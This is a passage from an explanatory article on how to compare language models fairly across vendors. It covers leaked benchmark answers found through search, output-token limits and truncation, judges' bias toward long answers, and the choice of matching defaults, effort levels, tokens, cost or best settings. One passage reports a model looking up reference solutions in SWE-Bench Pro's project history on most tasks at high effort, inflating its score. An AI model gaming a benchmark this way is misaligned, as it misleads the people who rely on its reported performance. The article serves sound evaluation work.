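Leaks also weaken OpenRouter's argument about its own tests. OpenRouter acknowledges that models may have memorised its public questions, but says that differences between search configurations remain meaningful because each comparison uses the same model. Using the same model controls for memorisation but not for leaked answers found through search, because one engine may index a leaked page that another doesn't, and 25 turns offer more chances to find it than one. Part of the large gain from 1 to 25 turns could come from leaks, though the published scores don't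 show how much.

An evaluator can block known sources of the benchmark, such as Hugging Face, the benchmark's own site and the sites that host its paper and code. The block list has to be the same for every model, and xAI's search accepts only five entries, so a test that includes it is limited to five. Copies on blogs, forums and mirror sites will still get through. Blocking a whole site can also remove legitimate evidence, which would be a serious loss if the questions are about machine learning.

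Evaluators can use logs to find some of the contamination that the block list misses, by checking the visited addresses and looking for queries that repeat a long stretch of the question. The fairest approach is then to drop a contaminated question for every model, not only for the one that found the answer, and to compare the scores before and after. Some vendors' records are incomplete, so a run may be contaminated even if its log shows no sign of it.

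A frozen collection keeps out the live copies, but it can't remove what a model learned in training. Without search on BrowseComp-Plus, o3 and GPT-5 answered 20% and 26% of the questions correctly, while no other model in the table exceeded 7.5%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the training data for these two models included BrowseComp. A run without search is an inexpensive way to check for this, although a high score could also mean that the model knows more.

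### Models trained with their own vendor's search

The main objection to a shared search tool is that it may disadvantage some models. A vendor can train its model with its own search tool, so the model learns which kinds of queries work and how the results look. Some of that skill may not carry over to an unfamiliar tool. OpenAI objects on similar grounds to harnesses that delete a model's earlier reasoning.

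OpenRouter's results give the objection some support. At 5 turns, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.0% with OpenAI's search and at most 59.8% with an outside engine. But at 1 turn OpenAI's search had no advantage over Perplexity, and at 25 turns it led the best outside engines by only 1.4 points. The 25-turn score for OpenAI's search comes from 100 questions, so its margin of error is more than 8 points either way.

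Even a real advantage wouldn't prove that training is the cause. OpenAI's search may find better pages or return more text, which would help any model. Giving Claude the same results through OpenAI's tool would test this, but OpenAI offers that tool only as part of its own models' responses.

Other results suggest that an unfamiliar tool needn't be a severe handicap. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in OpenRouter's DeepSearchQA tests, 77.0%, with an outside engine. GPT-5 scored about 10 points higher with a research retriever on frozen pages than with Google's API. For these models, the quality of the search results seems to matter more than whether they come from the vendor's own tool. But OpenRouter has no result for Opus 5 with Anthropic's search, so Opus may also be scoring lower than it would with that tool.

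The objection is stronger for models with narrow training. Chen and colleagues gave every model the same prompt except Search-R1, an open model trained specifically for search, which kept the prompt format it was trained on. They also left open how well a model trained with one type of retriever adapts to another.

An evaluator can rely less on any one tool by running the comparison with two quite different shared tools. If the same model wins with both, unfamiliarity with one of them is unlikely to explain the result. If the order changes, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the scores don't support a general ranking of the models' search ability.

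## How do output limits and answer length change scores?

Another setting limits how much a model can write. A low output limit can stop the model before it answers, which almost any benchmark counts as an error. When a person or a second model grades the text, the length of the visible answer can also change the grade, even if the content is no better.

### Running out of room

OpenAI's `max_output_tokens` limit covers the reasoning, the visible answer and some hidden formatting tokens. When a response reaches the limit, the API marks it "incomplete" and gives the limit as the reason. OpenAI warns that this can happen before the model has written any visible text, and the customer still pays for the reasoning. It recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output until developers know how many their prompts need. APIYI's *max tokens* page suggests starting at 64,000 for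 coding and long-form work on the Claude 5 models.

A harness that reads only the answer text receives an empty string in such a case, and can easily record it as a wrong answer. A customer reported an example on Google's developer forum, in a post titled *Regression bug in 2.5 family*. The customer set a limit of 100 tokens, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a statement about API compliance, and got back an empty text with the finish reason `MAX_TOKENS`. The response listed 10 prompt tokens and 109 tokens in total, so the model had generated 99 tokens without a visible word. It had probably used all of them for thinking, though the customer considered this a bug.

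Vendors differ in what they do when a request sets no output limit. The OpenAI row in the table comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, and the Claude maximums come from Anthropic's *Models overview*. The Gemini rows come from Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API*, *Gemini 2.5 Flash* and *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. The last two rows show the same open model at two hosts and come from Google's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* and EmpirioLabs' *gemma 4 26b a4b*.

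| Vendor or host, and model | If the request leaves the limit out | Maximum output (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | the response can run to the model's maximum | 128,000 |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.2 and the current Opus, Sonnet and Haiku (5.5) | not possible: the request must state `max_tokens` | 128,000 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | same | 64,000 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.1 | same | 32,000 |
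| Google, Gemini 4 models | default varies by model | 65,536 per streamed request, 32,768 per plain HTTP request; 1,048,576 with continuation |
| Google, Gemini 3.6 Flash | default varies by model | 65,536 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | the model's maximum | 65,535 |
| Google Cloud, Gemma 4 26B | – | 128,000 |
| EmpirioLabs, Gemma 4 26B | 8,192 at low or medium effort, 9,216 at high, 32,768 at max or with thinking off | 32,768 |

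Anthropic's rule is the safest for evaluators in one respect, because it makes them set an output limit explicitly in their code. They can still copy a small limit from a sample script. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* includes a sample request with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which is plenty for the one-sentence summary requested but far too low for a hard mathematics problem.

On Gemini 4, the limit depends on how the harness makes the call. When a long response reaches the limit for a single request, the API stops with the finish reason `CONTINUATION` and returns a token that the harness can send back to get the rest. Google's code library does this by default. A harness that makes plain HTTP requests has to do it itself, or it will grade only the first 32,768 tokens of the response. If it checks only for `MAX_TOKENS`, it may not detect that the response was cut off. Two evaluators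 could send the same settings to the same model and allow it up to 32 times as much text in one test as in the other.

EmpirioLabs ties the default output limit to the reasoning effort. Turning thinking off quadruples the limit, from 8,192 tokens at the default medium effort to 32,768. An evaluator who compares the model with and without thinking at the default limits therefore changes two settings at once, and gives the higher limit to the run that needs fewer tokens. EmpirioLabs also caps thinking tokens at each effort level, which should leave some room for the answer. But going from medium to high effort raises the combined limit for thinking and answer by only 1,024 tokens.

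The same token limit can allow different amounts of text on different models, even from one vendor. Anthropic changed how its models divide text into tokens with Claude Opus 4.7, and a given text now takes roughly 30% more tokens than on older models. A limit of 8,192 tokens on Fable 5.1 allows about as much text as 6,300 did before the change, so rerunning last year's test with the same limit gives the newer model less room to answer.

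### What truncation costs

Suppose the limit cuts off a share t of a model's responses, the harness marks all of those wrong, and the model gets a share p of the others right. Its score is

(1 − t)p

If p is 80%, the model scores 76% when the limit cuts off 5% of its responses, and 60% when it cuts off 25%.

A model that gets 80% of its finished answers right would probably score below 80% with more room, because reasoning models spend more tokens on complex problems and a limit therefore truncates hard questions more often than easy ones. If t is the share of questions truncated, p is the share of the rest that the model gets right, and q is the share of truncated questions it would have got right, its full score is (1 − t)p + tq, and truncation lowered its score by tq. With t at 25%, p at 80% and q at 40%, the full score is 70%, and the loss is 10 points, compared with 20 if q were also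 80%.

Truncation lowers scores less than it appears to, but the lost points come from the questions that best distinguish a strong model from a weaker one. In a hypothetical test with 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, models A and B both get 72 of the easy ones right. A solves 12 of the hard ones and B solves 6, so A wins by 84 to 78. But A solves hard questions by reasoning at length. If the output limit cuts off half of A's responses to them, including 6 it would have solved, A drops to 78 and the models tie. If it cuts off all 20, A loses by 72 to 78.

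Excluding truncated responses doesn't correct the score. When the limit cuts off 10 of A's responses, A gets 78 of the remaining 90 right, or 87%. This is higher than the 84% it would have scored on the full test, because the excluded questions were hard.

### The same limit for 23 models

An evaluator might try to avoid the problem by giving every model the same limit. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) did this to test whether volunteers in economics experiments could now hand their work to a language model. Economists pay these volunteers to do small, tedious jobs, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table, and use the results to measure effort. The study ran 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight such tasks, 20 times each, and sent each task as a picture.

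The researchers limited every model to 2,048 output tokens, including reasoning, and 120 seconds per answer "to ensure comparability". An answer that exceeded either limit counted as wrong. For models that adjust their own reasoning, they set effort to high and let reasoning use up to 80% of the tokens, which is about 1,640 for reasoning and 410 for the answer. The full 2,048 tokens are about a twelfth of the allowance OpenAI recommends starting with.

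The models got every addition right and scored at least 90% on three other simple tasks, such as decoding letters with a lookup table. They transcribed distorted text correctly 77.4% of the time. Accuracy was far lower on copying a string of special characters (37.0%), counting zeros (27.2%) and 6×6 Sudoku puzzles (25.0%). Belotti and colleagues attribute the low scores to the models' weaknesses: Sudoku requires reasoning about rows, columns and boxes at the same time, language models are known to count badly, and they tend to alter special characters.

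These explanations may be right, but the paper doesn't report how many answers ran over the limit, so truncation could explain some of the failures. High effort makes truncation more likely when the limit is low. Carlon and colleagues found that lower effort gave more accurate answers under those conditions, because the high-effort runs hadn't finished. Truncation is most likely to matter for Sudoku, since a solver that tries out possibilities in writing can easily fill 1,640 tokens. Copying nine characters from an image takes little reasoning, so misreading is a better explanation for failures on that task.

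The hard tasks were possible within the limit. GPT-5.2 solved 85% of the Sudokus, and Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the zeros correctly 85% of the time. Models that scored lower may be worse at Sudoku or may only need more words to solve one, and the published accuracy figures don't show which. The researchers recorded token totals and published their data, so someone could check how many answers ended near 2,048 tokens.

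The answer matters because Belotti and colleagues recommend that economists who worry about cheating choose tasks such as counting zeros, which the models mostly failed. A cheating volunteer could set a higher limit than 2,048 tokens. At GPT-5.4's price of $15 per million output tokens, an answer that uses all 2,048 tokens costs about 3 cents, and one four times as long costs about 12 cents. The study assumes a payment of 25 cents per correct answer, so the volunteer would still profit from the longer answers if most of them were right. An answer that used 25,000 tokens would cost 37.5 cents, so cheating would lose money.

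Setting the same token limit for every model favours those that reason briefly, and the tighter the limit, the more scores depend on brevity. This would be fair in a test of what each model can do for 3 cents an answer, but not in one meant to show which tasks the models cannot do. A looser limit, such as the 36,000 tokens that Du and colleagues allowed for research reports, distorts scores less.

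### Limits that the host enforces

A high output limit set in the request may not be applied. Epoch AI found that SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut responses off below their advertised limits. AtlasCloud, Mancer and Fireworks (through OpenRouter) returned some responses that were empty or broke off before the model had reached any limit. The companies may have fixed these faults since, but an evaluator has no reason to expect them and will usually find them only by looking at the raw responses.

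Epoch AI dropped the hosts Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras from its runs of gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond because their output limits were too low for the test. The model needs more than 32,000 tokens, and almost all of them must be reasoning, since the answer to each question is a single letter. A limit based on the length of the answer would be thousands of times too low.

A higher limit doesn't prevent every truncation. Epoch AI also saw a few "doom loops", in which a model repeats part of its response until it hits the limit. Raising the limit would only make these responses more expensive. Such a loop is usually the model's own failure, so it seems right to mark it wrong, whereas a response cut off in the middle of sound reasoning reflects the limit more than the model. Both return the same status. A few other responses hit Epoch AI's 10-minute time limit, which can cut off answers on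 a slow host that the same model would have finished on a faster one.

### When longer answers win

The length of the visible answer hardly matters when a program checks a multiple-choice letter or runs code, as long as the answer is complete. It matters a good deal when a person or a judge model picks the better of two answers, because both tend to prefer the longer one.

Asking a model for shorter or longer answers can change its benchmark score considerably. The classic demonstration uses AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A judge model compares each answer with one from a baseline model, and the score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested the baseline model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, against its own ordinary answers. It won 22.9% of comparisons when asked to be concise and 64.3%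 when asked to be verbose, a difference of 41 points.

They corrected for this with a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It predicts the judge's choice from three terms:

log-odds of winning = model term + φ × length difference + difficulty term

The length difference is the answer's length compared with the baseline's, and φ measures how strongly this difference affects the judge. After estimating the terms, the researchers removed the length term and calculated the win rate the model would have had if both answers were equally long. The concise version then had a win rate of 41.9% and the verbose version 51.6%, which reduced the gap between them from 41 points to about 10. The correlation between the benchmark's rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models' answers, also rose from 0.94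 to 0.98.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who vote on Chatbot Arena also like long answers. The correction also can't separate padding from substance. If a model's answers are longer because they include a warning that the reader needs, the correction removes some of the credit for the warning along with the credit for length. The correction is better suited to comparing models than to comparing products, because customers receive a product's answers at their original length.

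Length bias persists with newer models and web search. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who compared answers by models with web access. Longer answers tended to win, as did answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't support the claims. Deeper retrieval may therefore raise a model's score even when it doesn't make the answer more accurate, because a model that reads more pages has more to write about and more to cite.

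Grading with a checklist, as in HealthBench, avoids comparing long answers directly with short ones, but it still favors length. An answer that covers more points can score higher by meeting more criteria, unless the checklist also deducts marks for irrelevant or harmful material.

### Verbosity settings

Answer length also depends partly on vendor settings. OpenAI's verbosity parameter can be low, medium or high, and GPT-5, the first model to have it, defaulted to medium. *LLM Reasoning Modes (5/6)*, a post on maju-tech's personal blog, points out that verbosity is separate from reasoning effort, so a request can combine high effort with low verbosity to get a brief answer after long reasoning. If an evaluator doesn't set verbosity, OpenAI's default affects how detailed the answers are, which may raise or lower the scores a judge model gives them.

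Claude has no separate verbosity setting, and except on models such as Fable 5.2, its effort level also affects the length of the answer. If a judged score rises at higher effort, it is therefore hard to tell whether the model reasoned better or only wrote more. With an OpenAI model, the evaluator can hold verbosity fixed while raising effort, although longer reasoning could still lead to longer answers. A comparison between the two vendors at several effort levels could then show a steeper improvement for Claude partly because the judge favors longer answers.

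Evaluators can request a length in the prompt, such as 500 words, with every vendor's models. Models follow such instructions with varying precision, so the evaluator still has to count the words. The instruction also changes the test a little, because a model that writes well at its usual length may be poor at condensing.

### When longer answers lose

Graders who check facts can have the opposite bias, because every additional claim is another chance to be wrong. If each claim in an answer has a 98% chance of being true, and the claims are independent, an answer with 10 claims is free of errors 82% of the time and one with 40 claims only 45% of the time. A benchmark that fails an answer for a single mistake would therefore score the longer answer much lower on average, even though its individual claims are just as reliable. DeepSearchQA comes close to this rule, but it penalises a missing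 item as severely as a wrong one, so a short answer can also be penalised.

Scoring the share of claims that are true avoids punishing length as such, but it rewards caution. A model can do well by stating a few things that it is sure of and leaving out the rest. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, proposed a measure that also gives credit for coverage. A judge model splits the answer into separate facts and checks each one with Google searches. If S is the number of supported facts and N the number of unsupported ones, then

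precision P = S / (S + N)

recall R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

K is the number of supported facts a reader would want. Each supported fact raises the score until the answer contains K of them, after which more facts earn no extra credit.

The choice of K, the number of true claims needed for full recall, can determine which model wins. Suppose a brief answer makes 20 claims, of which 19 are true, and a long one makes 60, of which 54 are true. On precision alone, the brief answer wins by 95% to 90%. With K at 15, both have full recall and the brief answer still wins on F1, by 97% to 95%. With K at 64, the long answer wins by 87% to 45%. An evaluator who publishes only the final scores hides a choice about how long a good answer should be, and that choice may favor or penalize a vendor's default verbosity.

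## What should be held equal?

Two vendors' models rarely offer the same settings, so an evaluator has to decide what to hold equal. The options are to leave both models at their defaults, set both to the same named effort level, give them the same number of tokens, spend the same amount of money on them, or run each at its own best setting. Each option measures something different, and the choice can change which model ranks higher.

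The earlier invented example, in which model A defaults to medium and model B to high, shows how much they can differ. The table adds the results missing from that example. For simplicity, we assume that only output tokens cost money.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: score | 50 | 60 | 66 |
| A: tokens per question | 2,000 | 6,000 | 20,000 |
| A: cost per question, at $10 per million tokens | $0.02 | $0.06 | $0.20 |
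| B: score | 54 | 59 | 63 |
| B: tokens per question | 4,000 | 12,000 | 40,000 |
| B: cost per question, at $2 per million tokens | $0.008 | $0.024 | $0.08 |

Applied to these six results, the five rules give the following comparisons.

| Rule | Question it answers | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor defaults | Which service does better for a customer who sets nothing? | 60 | 63 | B by 3 |
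| Same named level (high) | Which model does better at the setting its vendor calls high? | 66 | 63 | A by 3 |
| Same tokens (6,000) | Which model does more with a given number of tokens? | 60 | about 56 | A by about 4 |
| Same cost ($0.06) | Which model does more for a given price? | 60 | about 62 | B by about 2 |
| Best setting | Which model can reach the higher score? | 66 | 63 | A by 3 |

### Vendor defaults

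Most customers probably leave the setting at its default. An evaluator who does the same also can't tune it to favour a model. Three levels for each model make nine possible pairings, and the results range from a 13-point lead for B to a 12-point lead for A. Someone who wanted either model to win could find a suitable pairing and a reason for choosing it.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, apply this rule with unusual care. They tested 15 open-weight models on 24 everyday, business and technical tasks, such as booking a train trip or matching invoices to purchase orders. Their harness sends no reasoning parameter and sets the reasoning field in the agent software to null so that the software can't fill in its own default. A proxy program between the harness and the model logs every request and stops the batch if one contains a reasoning parameter.

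Fourteen of the models reasoned by default, and one small model from Liquid AI did not. Zhu and colleagues call the policy "a configuration choice, not a claim that computation is equated across models". They are right to add this caveat, because if the Liquid AI model scored badly, this test couldn't show whether reasoning would have helped.

The evaluator still has choices to make under this rule. Zhu and colleagues gave every model the same output limits, 16,384 tokens per request and 98,304 per attempt at a task. They raised both limits before the main test because lower ones had cut off successful work by models that reason by default.

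The rule's main fault is that it lets vendors choose the settings. If A's vendor changed the default to high, A would go from 3 points behind to 3 points ahead with no change to the model. Customers would pay more than three times as much per question, which gives vendors a reason not to raise defaults merely to improve their scores. But that doesn't make two vendors' defaults equivalent.

Omitting a setting may not have exactly the same effect as setting it to its documented default. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 competition mathematics problems, five times each with effort set to high and five times each with the setting omitted. Anthropic documents high as this model's default, so the two conditions should have matched. Accuracy was similar, at 92.7% and 91.3%, but a call cost 8.0 cents with the explicit setting and 7.0 cents without it (95% confidence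 interval for the difference: 0.2 to 2.0 cents). The cost difference could still be due to chance or to the fixed order in which Moon sent the requests. The applied default was clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, because the API's responses listed the effort level as medium.

### The same named level

Setting both models to high reasoning effort takes one line of code, and any reader can repeat it. It also removes the most obvious mismatch between their default settings.

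But two vendors' high-effort settings may produce very different amounts of reasoning. In *CLASHarness*, Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested how well models handle conflicting reports from other agents. At high effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash used 8,826 reasoning tokens per task and Claude Opus 5 used 553, a 16-fold difference.

Which model scores higher can also depend on the level. Model A leads by 3 points at high and by 1 at medium, but model B leads by 4 at low. An evaluator who adopts this rule still has to choose a level, and could choose one that favours a particular model, which the defaults rule prevents.

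The rule is more useful as a check on another rule. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) tested models on picking the right dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. Their main leaderboard shows each model at its best level, which favors GPT-5.5 over Gemini 3.1 Pro because GPT-5.5 has an xhigh level and Gemini stops at high. So they also compared models at high, where GPT-5.5 scored 95.2%, Gemini 94.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 94.2%. They conclude that the extra level doesn't explain GPT-5.5's lead.

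GPT-5.5 and Gemini stay in the same order, but the lead shrinks from 0.7 points to 0.3, so more than half of the original lead came from the extra level. Neither lead is clearly larger than chance could produce. The check also replaces Claude Fable 5, which came second on the main leaderboard, with Opus 4.8, so it doesn't show that the order of the top three holds.

### The same number of tokens

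Tokens are a useful basis for comparison because evaluators can count them, whereas a vendor can change what "high" effort means from one model to the next. Most of the newest models no longer let evaluators request a particular amount of reasoning, so evaluators have to test several effort levels, count the tokens used at each and estimate scores for the token counts in between.

B has no result at 6,000 tokens, which falls between its low and medium levels. The usual way to estimate the missing score is to interpolate on a logarithmic scale, because scores tend to rise by similar amounts each time the number of tokens is multiplied by the same factor. If a model scores s₁ with x₁ tokens and s₂ with x₂, the estimate for x tokens is

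s(x) = s₁ + (s₂ − s₁) × log(x / x₁) / log(x₂ / x₁)

For B at 6,000 tokens, this gives

54 + 5 × log(6,000 / 4,000) / log(12,000 / 4,000) = 54 + 5 × 0.369 = 55.8

The same formula gives B's score at equal cost. At $2 per million, $0.06 buys 30,000 tokens, which lies between medium and high:

59 + 4 × log(30,000 / 12,000) / log(40,000 / 12,000) = 59 + 4 × 0.761 = 62.0

Interpolating on a linear scale would lower both estimates by about half a point without changing the winners. An evaluator could obtain these lower scores by mixing levels. For example, running a random quarter of the questions at medium and the rest at low would use an average of 6,000 tokens per question and give B an expected score of 55.25.

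The 6,000-token figure is an average over all questions. Capping every response at 6,000 tokens would be a harsher test, because it would truncate the longer ones.

### Why equal tokens are not equal work

Models use different tokenizers, the components that divide text into tokens. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) gives the example of "antidisestablishmentarianism", which is 4 tokens for one model and 9 for some others. The paper concludes that raw token counts are a poor basis for comparing models.

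How much this matters depends on the text. In *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026), the highest token count for the same English text was 1.22 times the lowest, and the ratio for programming languages was between 1.09 and 1.21. For Tamil and Khmer, it was more than 5. An equal-token comparison could therefore be meaningless in Tamil but only slightly off in English.

*OckBench* (2025) suggests that differences between tokenizers matter little. The researchers ran one model's complete outputs, including its long reasoning, through the tokenizers of several mainstream models. The totals differed by at most 10%, far less than the 16-fold difference in reasoning tokens that Lai and colleagues found. But *OckBench* predates Anthropic's change of tokenizer, which raised token counts by roughly 30%.

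If B's tokenizer in the example produced 30% more tokens than A's, B would need 7,800 tokens to write what A writes in 6,000. B scores about 57 at that count, so A would still win, but its lead would fall from 4 points to 3. With real models, the evaluator can recount the visible text with a common tokenizer, but not the reasoning that vendors hide.

Vendors also report tokens differently. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) tested six models on a game in which one copy of a model asks yes-or-no questions to identify which of up to 1,024 paragraphs a second copy has been shown. OpenAI's output total includes reasoning tokens, whereas xAI lists them separately. Treating xAI's total the same way as OpenAI's would have understated xAI's costs by about 90%.

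Even a perfect token count would not measure computation, because larger models do more of it per token. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters the model uses for each token, which the leading vendors don't publish. Prices give a rough hint. In the tests by Lai and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 used almost the same number of tokens at high effort, 511 million and 497 million. Opus completed 25.2% of the tasks and Sonnet 20.8%, but Opus cost $2,631 and Sonnet $1,031. Even at low effort, Opus cost $1,848, so these results include no pair of effort levels at which the two models cost the same.

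The hardware needed to produce a token also varies, even for the same model. *Token-as-a-Utility* calculates that the relative cost of producing an output token falls by a factor of 22.5 when a graphics card serves 70 requests at once instead of one. This doesn't affect benchmark scores, but it makes token counts a bad proxy for hardware use.

### The same cost

Holding cost equal solves some of these problems. A tokenizer that splits text into more pieces produces a larger bill, vendors usually charge more per token for their larger models, and web access adds search fees. For a developer with a fixed budget, cost is the natural quantity to hold equal. B wins at $0.06 because its tokens cost a fifth as much as A's, which lets it use five times as many.

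But prices also reflect business decisions. If B's vendor raised its price from $2 to $5 per million tokens, $0.06 would buy only 12,000 tokens. B would then score 59 and lose by a point, although neither model had changed. A ranking at equal cost should therefore give the date of its prices, and it is weak evidence of which model is more capable.

Evaluators also have to measure the cost, because they can't infer it from list prices. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (2026), which Moon cites, found that in about a third of 336 comparisons between two models, the model with the lower list price actually cost more, largely because the models used different amounts of reasoning.

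A lower effort level doesn't guarantee a lower bill. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) looked at tasks that a model solved at every level. With reasoning set to none, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls per task and cost 4.6 times as much as at low, where it averaged 5.4 calls. It saved on reasoning at none but had to reread a growing conversation many more times.

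The harness also affects cost. Vendors charge less for text they have cached, or stored from an earlier request, but caching works better with some vendors than others. In Potash's largest games, the models reused about 2 million cached tokens per game at Anthropic, 1.3 million at Google and 127,000 at OpenAI, although the documents were the same.

Average cost can be hard to estimate from a short benchmark because a few questions cost far more than the rest. When Moon ran Claude Fable 5 once on each of the 30 mathematics problems, the median cost was 10 cents and the highest was $1.99. The average was 22 cents, with a 95% interval of 11 to 37 cents, so an evaluator who matched another model to that average could be wrong by nearly a factor of two.

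Time is another possible measure, and people waiting for an answer may care about it most. But speed depends on the vendor's hardware and how busy it is. Grok 4.6 took 25 hours to play the 68 games in Potash's test, while Gemini 3.8 Flash took less than 4. Claude Opus 5 took 12.7 hours, including long waits during an outage. Zhu and colleagues ran their models on three kinds of machine and compared times only within each kind.

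### Each model at its best setting

The best-setting rule avoids testing a model at an effort level that doesn't suit it. Potash argues for a version of it over matching token counts, which would force models to run at settings their makers didn't intend. The rule is also the right one for finding out whether a model can do something at all. If a safety test asks whether a model can break into a company's network, a failure at medium effort is weak evidence that it can't.

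Its main fault is that the models may differ widely in token use and cost. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) reports that, at their highest reasoning levels, Claude Opus 4.6 (max) averaged 1,076 reasoning tokens per trial and GPT-5.2 (xhigh) averaged 7,611. In the invented example, A wins with a score of 66 at $0.20 per question, while B scores 63 at $0.08.

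The evaluator also has to find the best reasoning effort level, which isn't always the highest. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. It solved 76 at high and 73 at xhigh, where it solved five tasks it had failed at high but failed eight it had solved. With only one run per task at each level, that drop could easily be chance.

At high effort in Potash's game, Gemini 3.8 Flash used 30,000 to 61,000 tokens reasoning about a single question and reached its 64,000-token output limit before finishing the answer. Potash therefore ran it at medium effort, where it won 55 of 68 games and came second.

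Potash didn't quite follow the rule for the other models, though. The paper describes their setting as each model's maximum, but the copy asking questions ran at high and the copy answering them ran at medium. Potash's list of settings shows that Anthropic's scale goes up to max and xAI's to xhigh. Claude Opus 5 came last with 28 wins, and wrong answers from the copy running at medium caused 82% of its failures, so it might have done better at its real maximum.

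A model can also score high at its best setting by looking up answers instead of solving the tasks. SWE-Bench Pro originally included each software project's history, where a model could look up the reference solution. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol did this on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. After they removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. On the original benchmark, the best-scoring effort level was therefore one at which the model looked up the answer on most tasks.

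The best way to use a model may also involve more than one effort level. Sun and colleagues also tried starting at the lowest level and moving up only when a correctness check failed. This solved at least as many tasks as the top level for every model and benchmark. But it gives the model several attempts and needs a reliable check, so comparing it with a single run at the top level isn't entirely fair.

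### Curves instead of single scores

Some researchers prefer to compare models across a range of compute levels instead of picking one. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Brown argues that single-number benchmarks obscure what models can do and proposes plotting performance against the computation used to answer. AISI makes a similar complaint about agent evaluations, and McFadyen and colleagues published curves of this kind.

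Brown, who works at OpenAI, explained the problem in the No Priors interview *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026). GPT-5.5 scored only a few points higher than GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's launch table, and people doubted that it was a big improvement. But GPT-5.4 thought for much longer at its maximum setting. Brown says the improvement is substantial after controlling for thinking time.

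Brown argues that it is no longer practical to let both models reason until their scores stop rising, because a current model with a suitable harness can keep improving for weeks on some benchmarks. Evaluators should therefore set a budget in tokens, money or time, or plot the score against one of these. OpenAI benefits from this argument in the case of GPT-5.5, but it applies equally to other vendors' models.

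Curves also show when an evaluator has inflated a score, which is easy to do by running a model five times and having a judge pick the best answer. On a chart with total tokens on the horizontal axis, that result would appear five times as far to the right.

If s(x) is a model's score when it spends x, in tokens, money or time, an evaluator can take several different measures from the curve:

- Score at fixed expenditure is s(x) at one chosen value of x. The same-tokens and same-cost rules both use this measure.
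- Expenditure at fixed score is the smallest x at which the model reaches a chosen score.
- Score at the plateau is the score at the point where spending more adds very little. The evaluator has to decide how little counts.

At a fixed score of 60, A needs 6,000 tokens and B about 16,200, but A costs 6 cents and B 3.2 cents. The models can't be compared at a fixed score of 66, because B never reaches it. Neither model's score plateaus in the data. Going from medium to high uses 3.3 times as many tokens and still adds 6 points for A and 4 for B.

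Curves don't remove the need to choose what to hold equal, because someone still has to choose the horizontal axis. The same six results can produce two charts that each look conclusive but favor different models. Across the whole range where both models have results, A leads when scores are plotted against tokens (4,000 to 20,000), but B leads when they are plotted against cost ($0.02 to $0.08).

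Curves can also cross. Above about 11 cents per question, A scores more than 63, the highest score B reaches at any level. If B has no higher setting, B is better for small budgets and A for large ones, so there is no single ranking. An evaluator could create one by averaging each curve over a range of budgets, but the ranking could then depend on the range chosen.

Cost is the more practical objection. Sun and colleagues spent about $14,000 testing eight models at their various effort levels, and still left out the max level for the commercial models because of the price. They also ran each agent task only once per level. Omitting the top level leaves a serious gap if the curve is meant to show how far a model can go.

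Brown suggests measuring up to an affordable budget and projecting the rest, but notes that there has been little research on how to do this. Projecting scores is risky. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic cost axis means that cost grows exponentially with score. The line can't stay straight forever, since no score can exceed 100%. Such charts also make large cost differences look small, which can mislead readers when the systems never ran at the same cost.

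An evaluator can draw the curve by testing each effort level separately or by recording how a single long run progresses. The two methods can give quite different scores at the same number of tokens, as Carlon and colleagues showed by interrupting high-effort runs.

### Choosing a rule

When comparing products, default settings suit customers who won't change them, and equal cost suits customers with a budget. When comparing models, no rule for matching settings makes the amount of thinking truly equal, so a lead is more convincing if it holds under more than one rule.

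Claude Opus 5.5's lead over Gemini 4 Argon on CursorBench 4.0 does fairly well by this standard. Argon is narrowly ahead at default settings, but Opus leads under the other four rules, with "high" as the named level.

A's lead over B, by contrast, depends on the budget. A uses tokens more efficiently and reaches the higher score, but B is the better buy for anyone spending less than about 11 cents a question. Calling either one the better model is therefore accurate only if the budget is stated.

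## How should a comparison be run and reported?

Once an evaluator has decided what to hold equal, most of the remaining work is checking that each API does what the plan assumes. It is cheapest to do this before the main run, in roughly this order:

1. Write down the question, including whether the test compares models or products and which of the five rules applies. "Which model answers research questions better at 50 cents each?" settles most of the later choices. "Which model is better?" settles none of them.
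2. List every setting for every vendor, with its default and the date of the page that documents it. Include prices, which change between versions: Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1 and $40 for Fable 5.2. Include the interface too. Epoch AI cites a report by the developer MiniMax of a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own API and the standard Chat Completions format.
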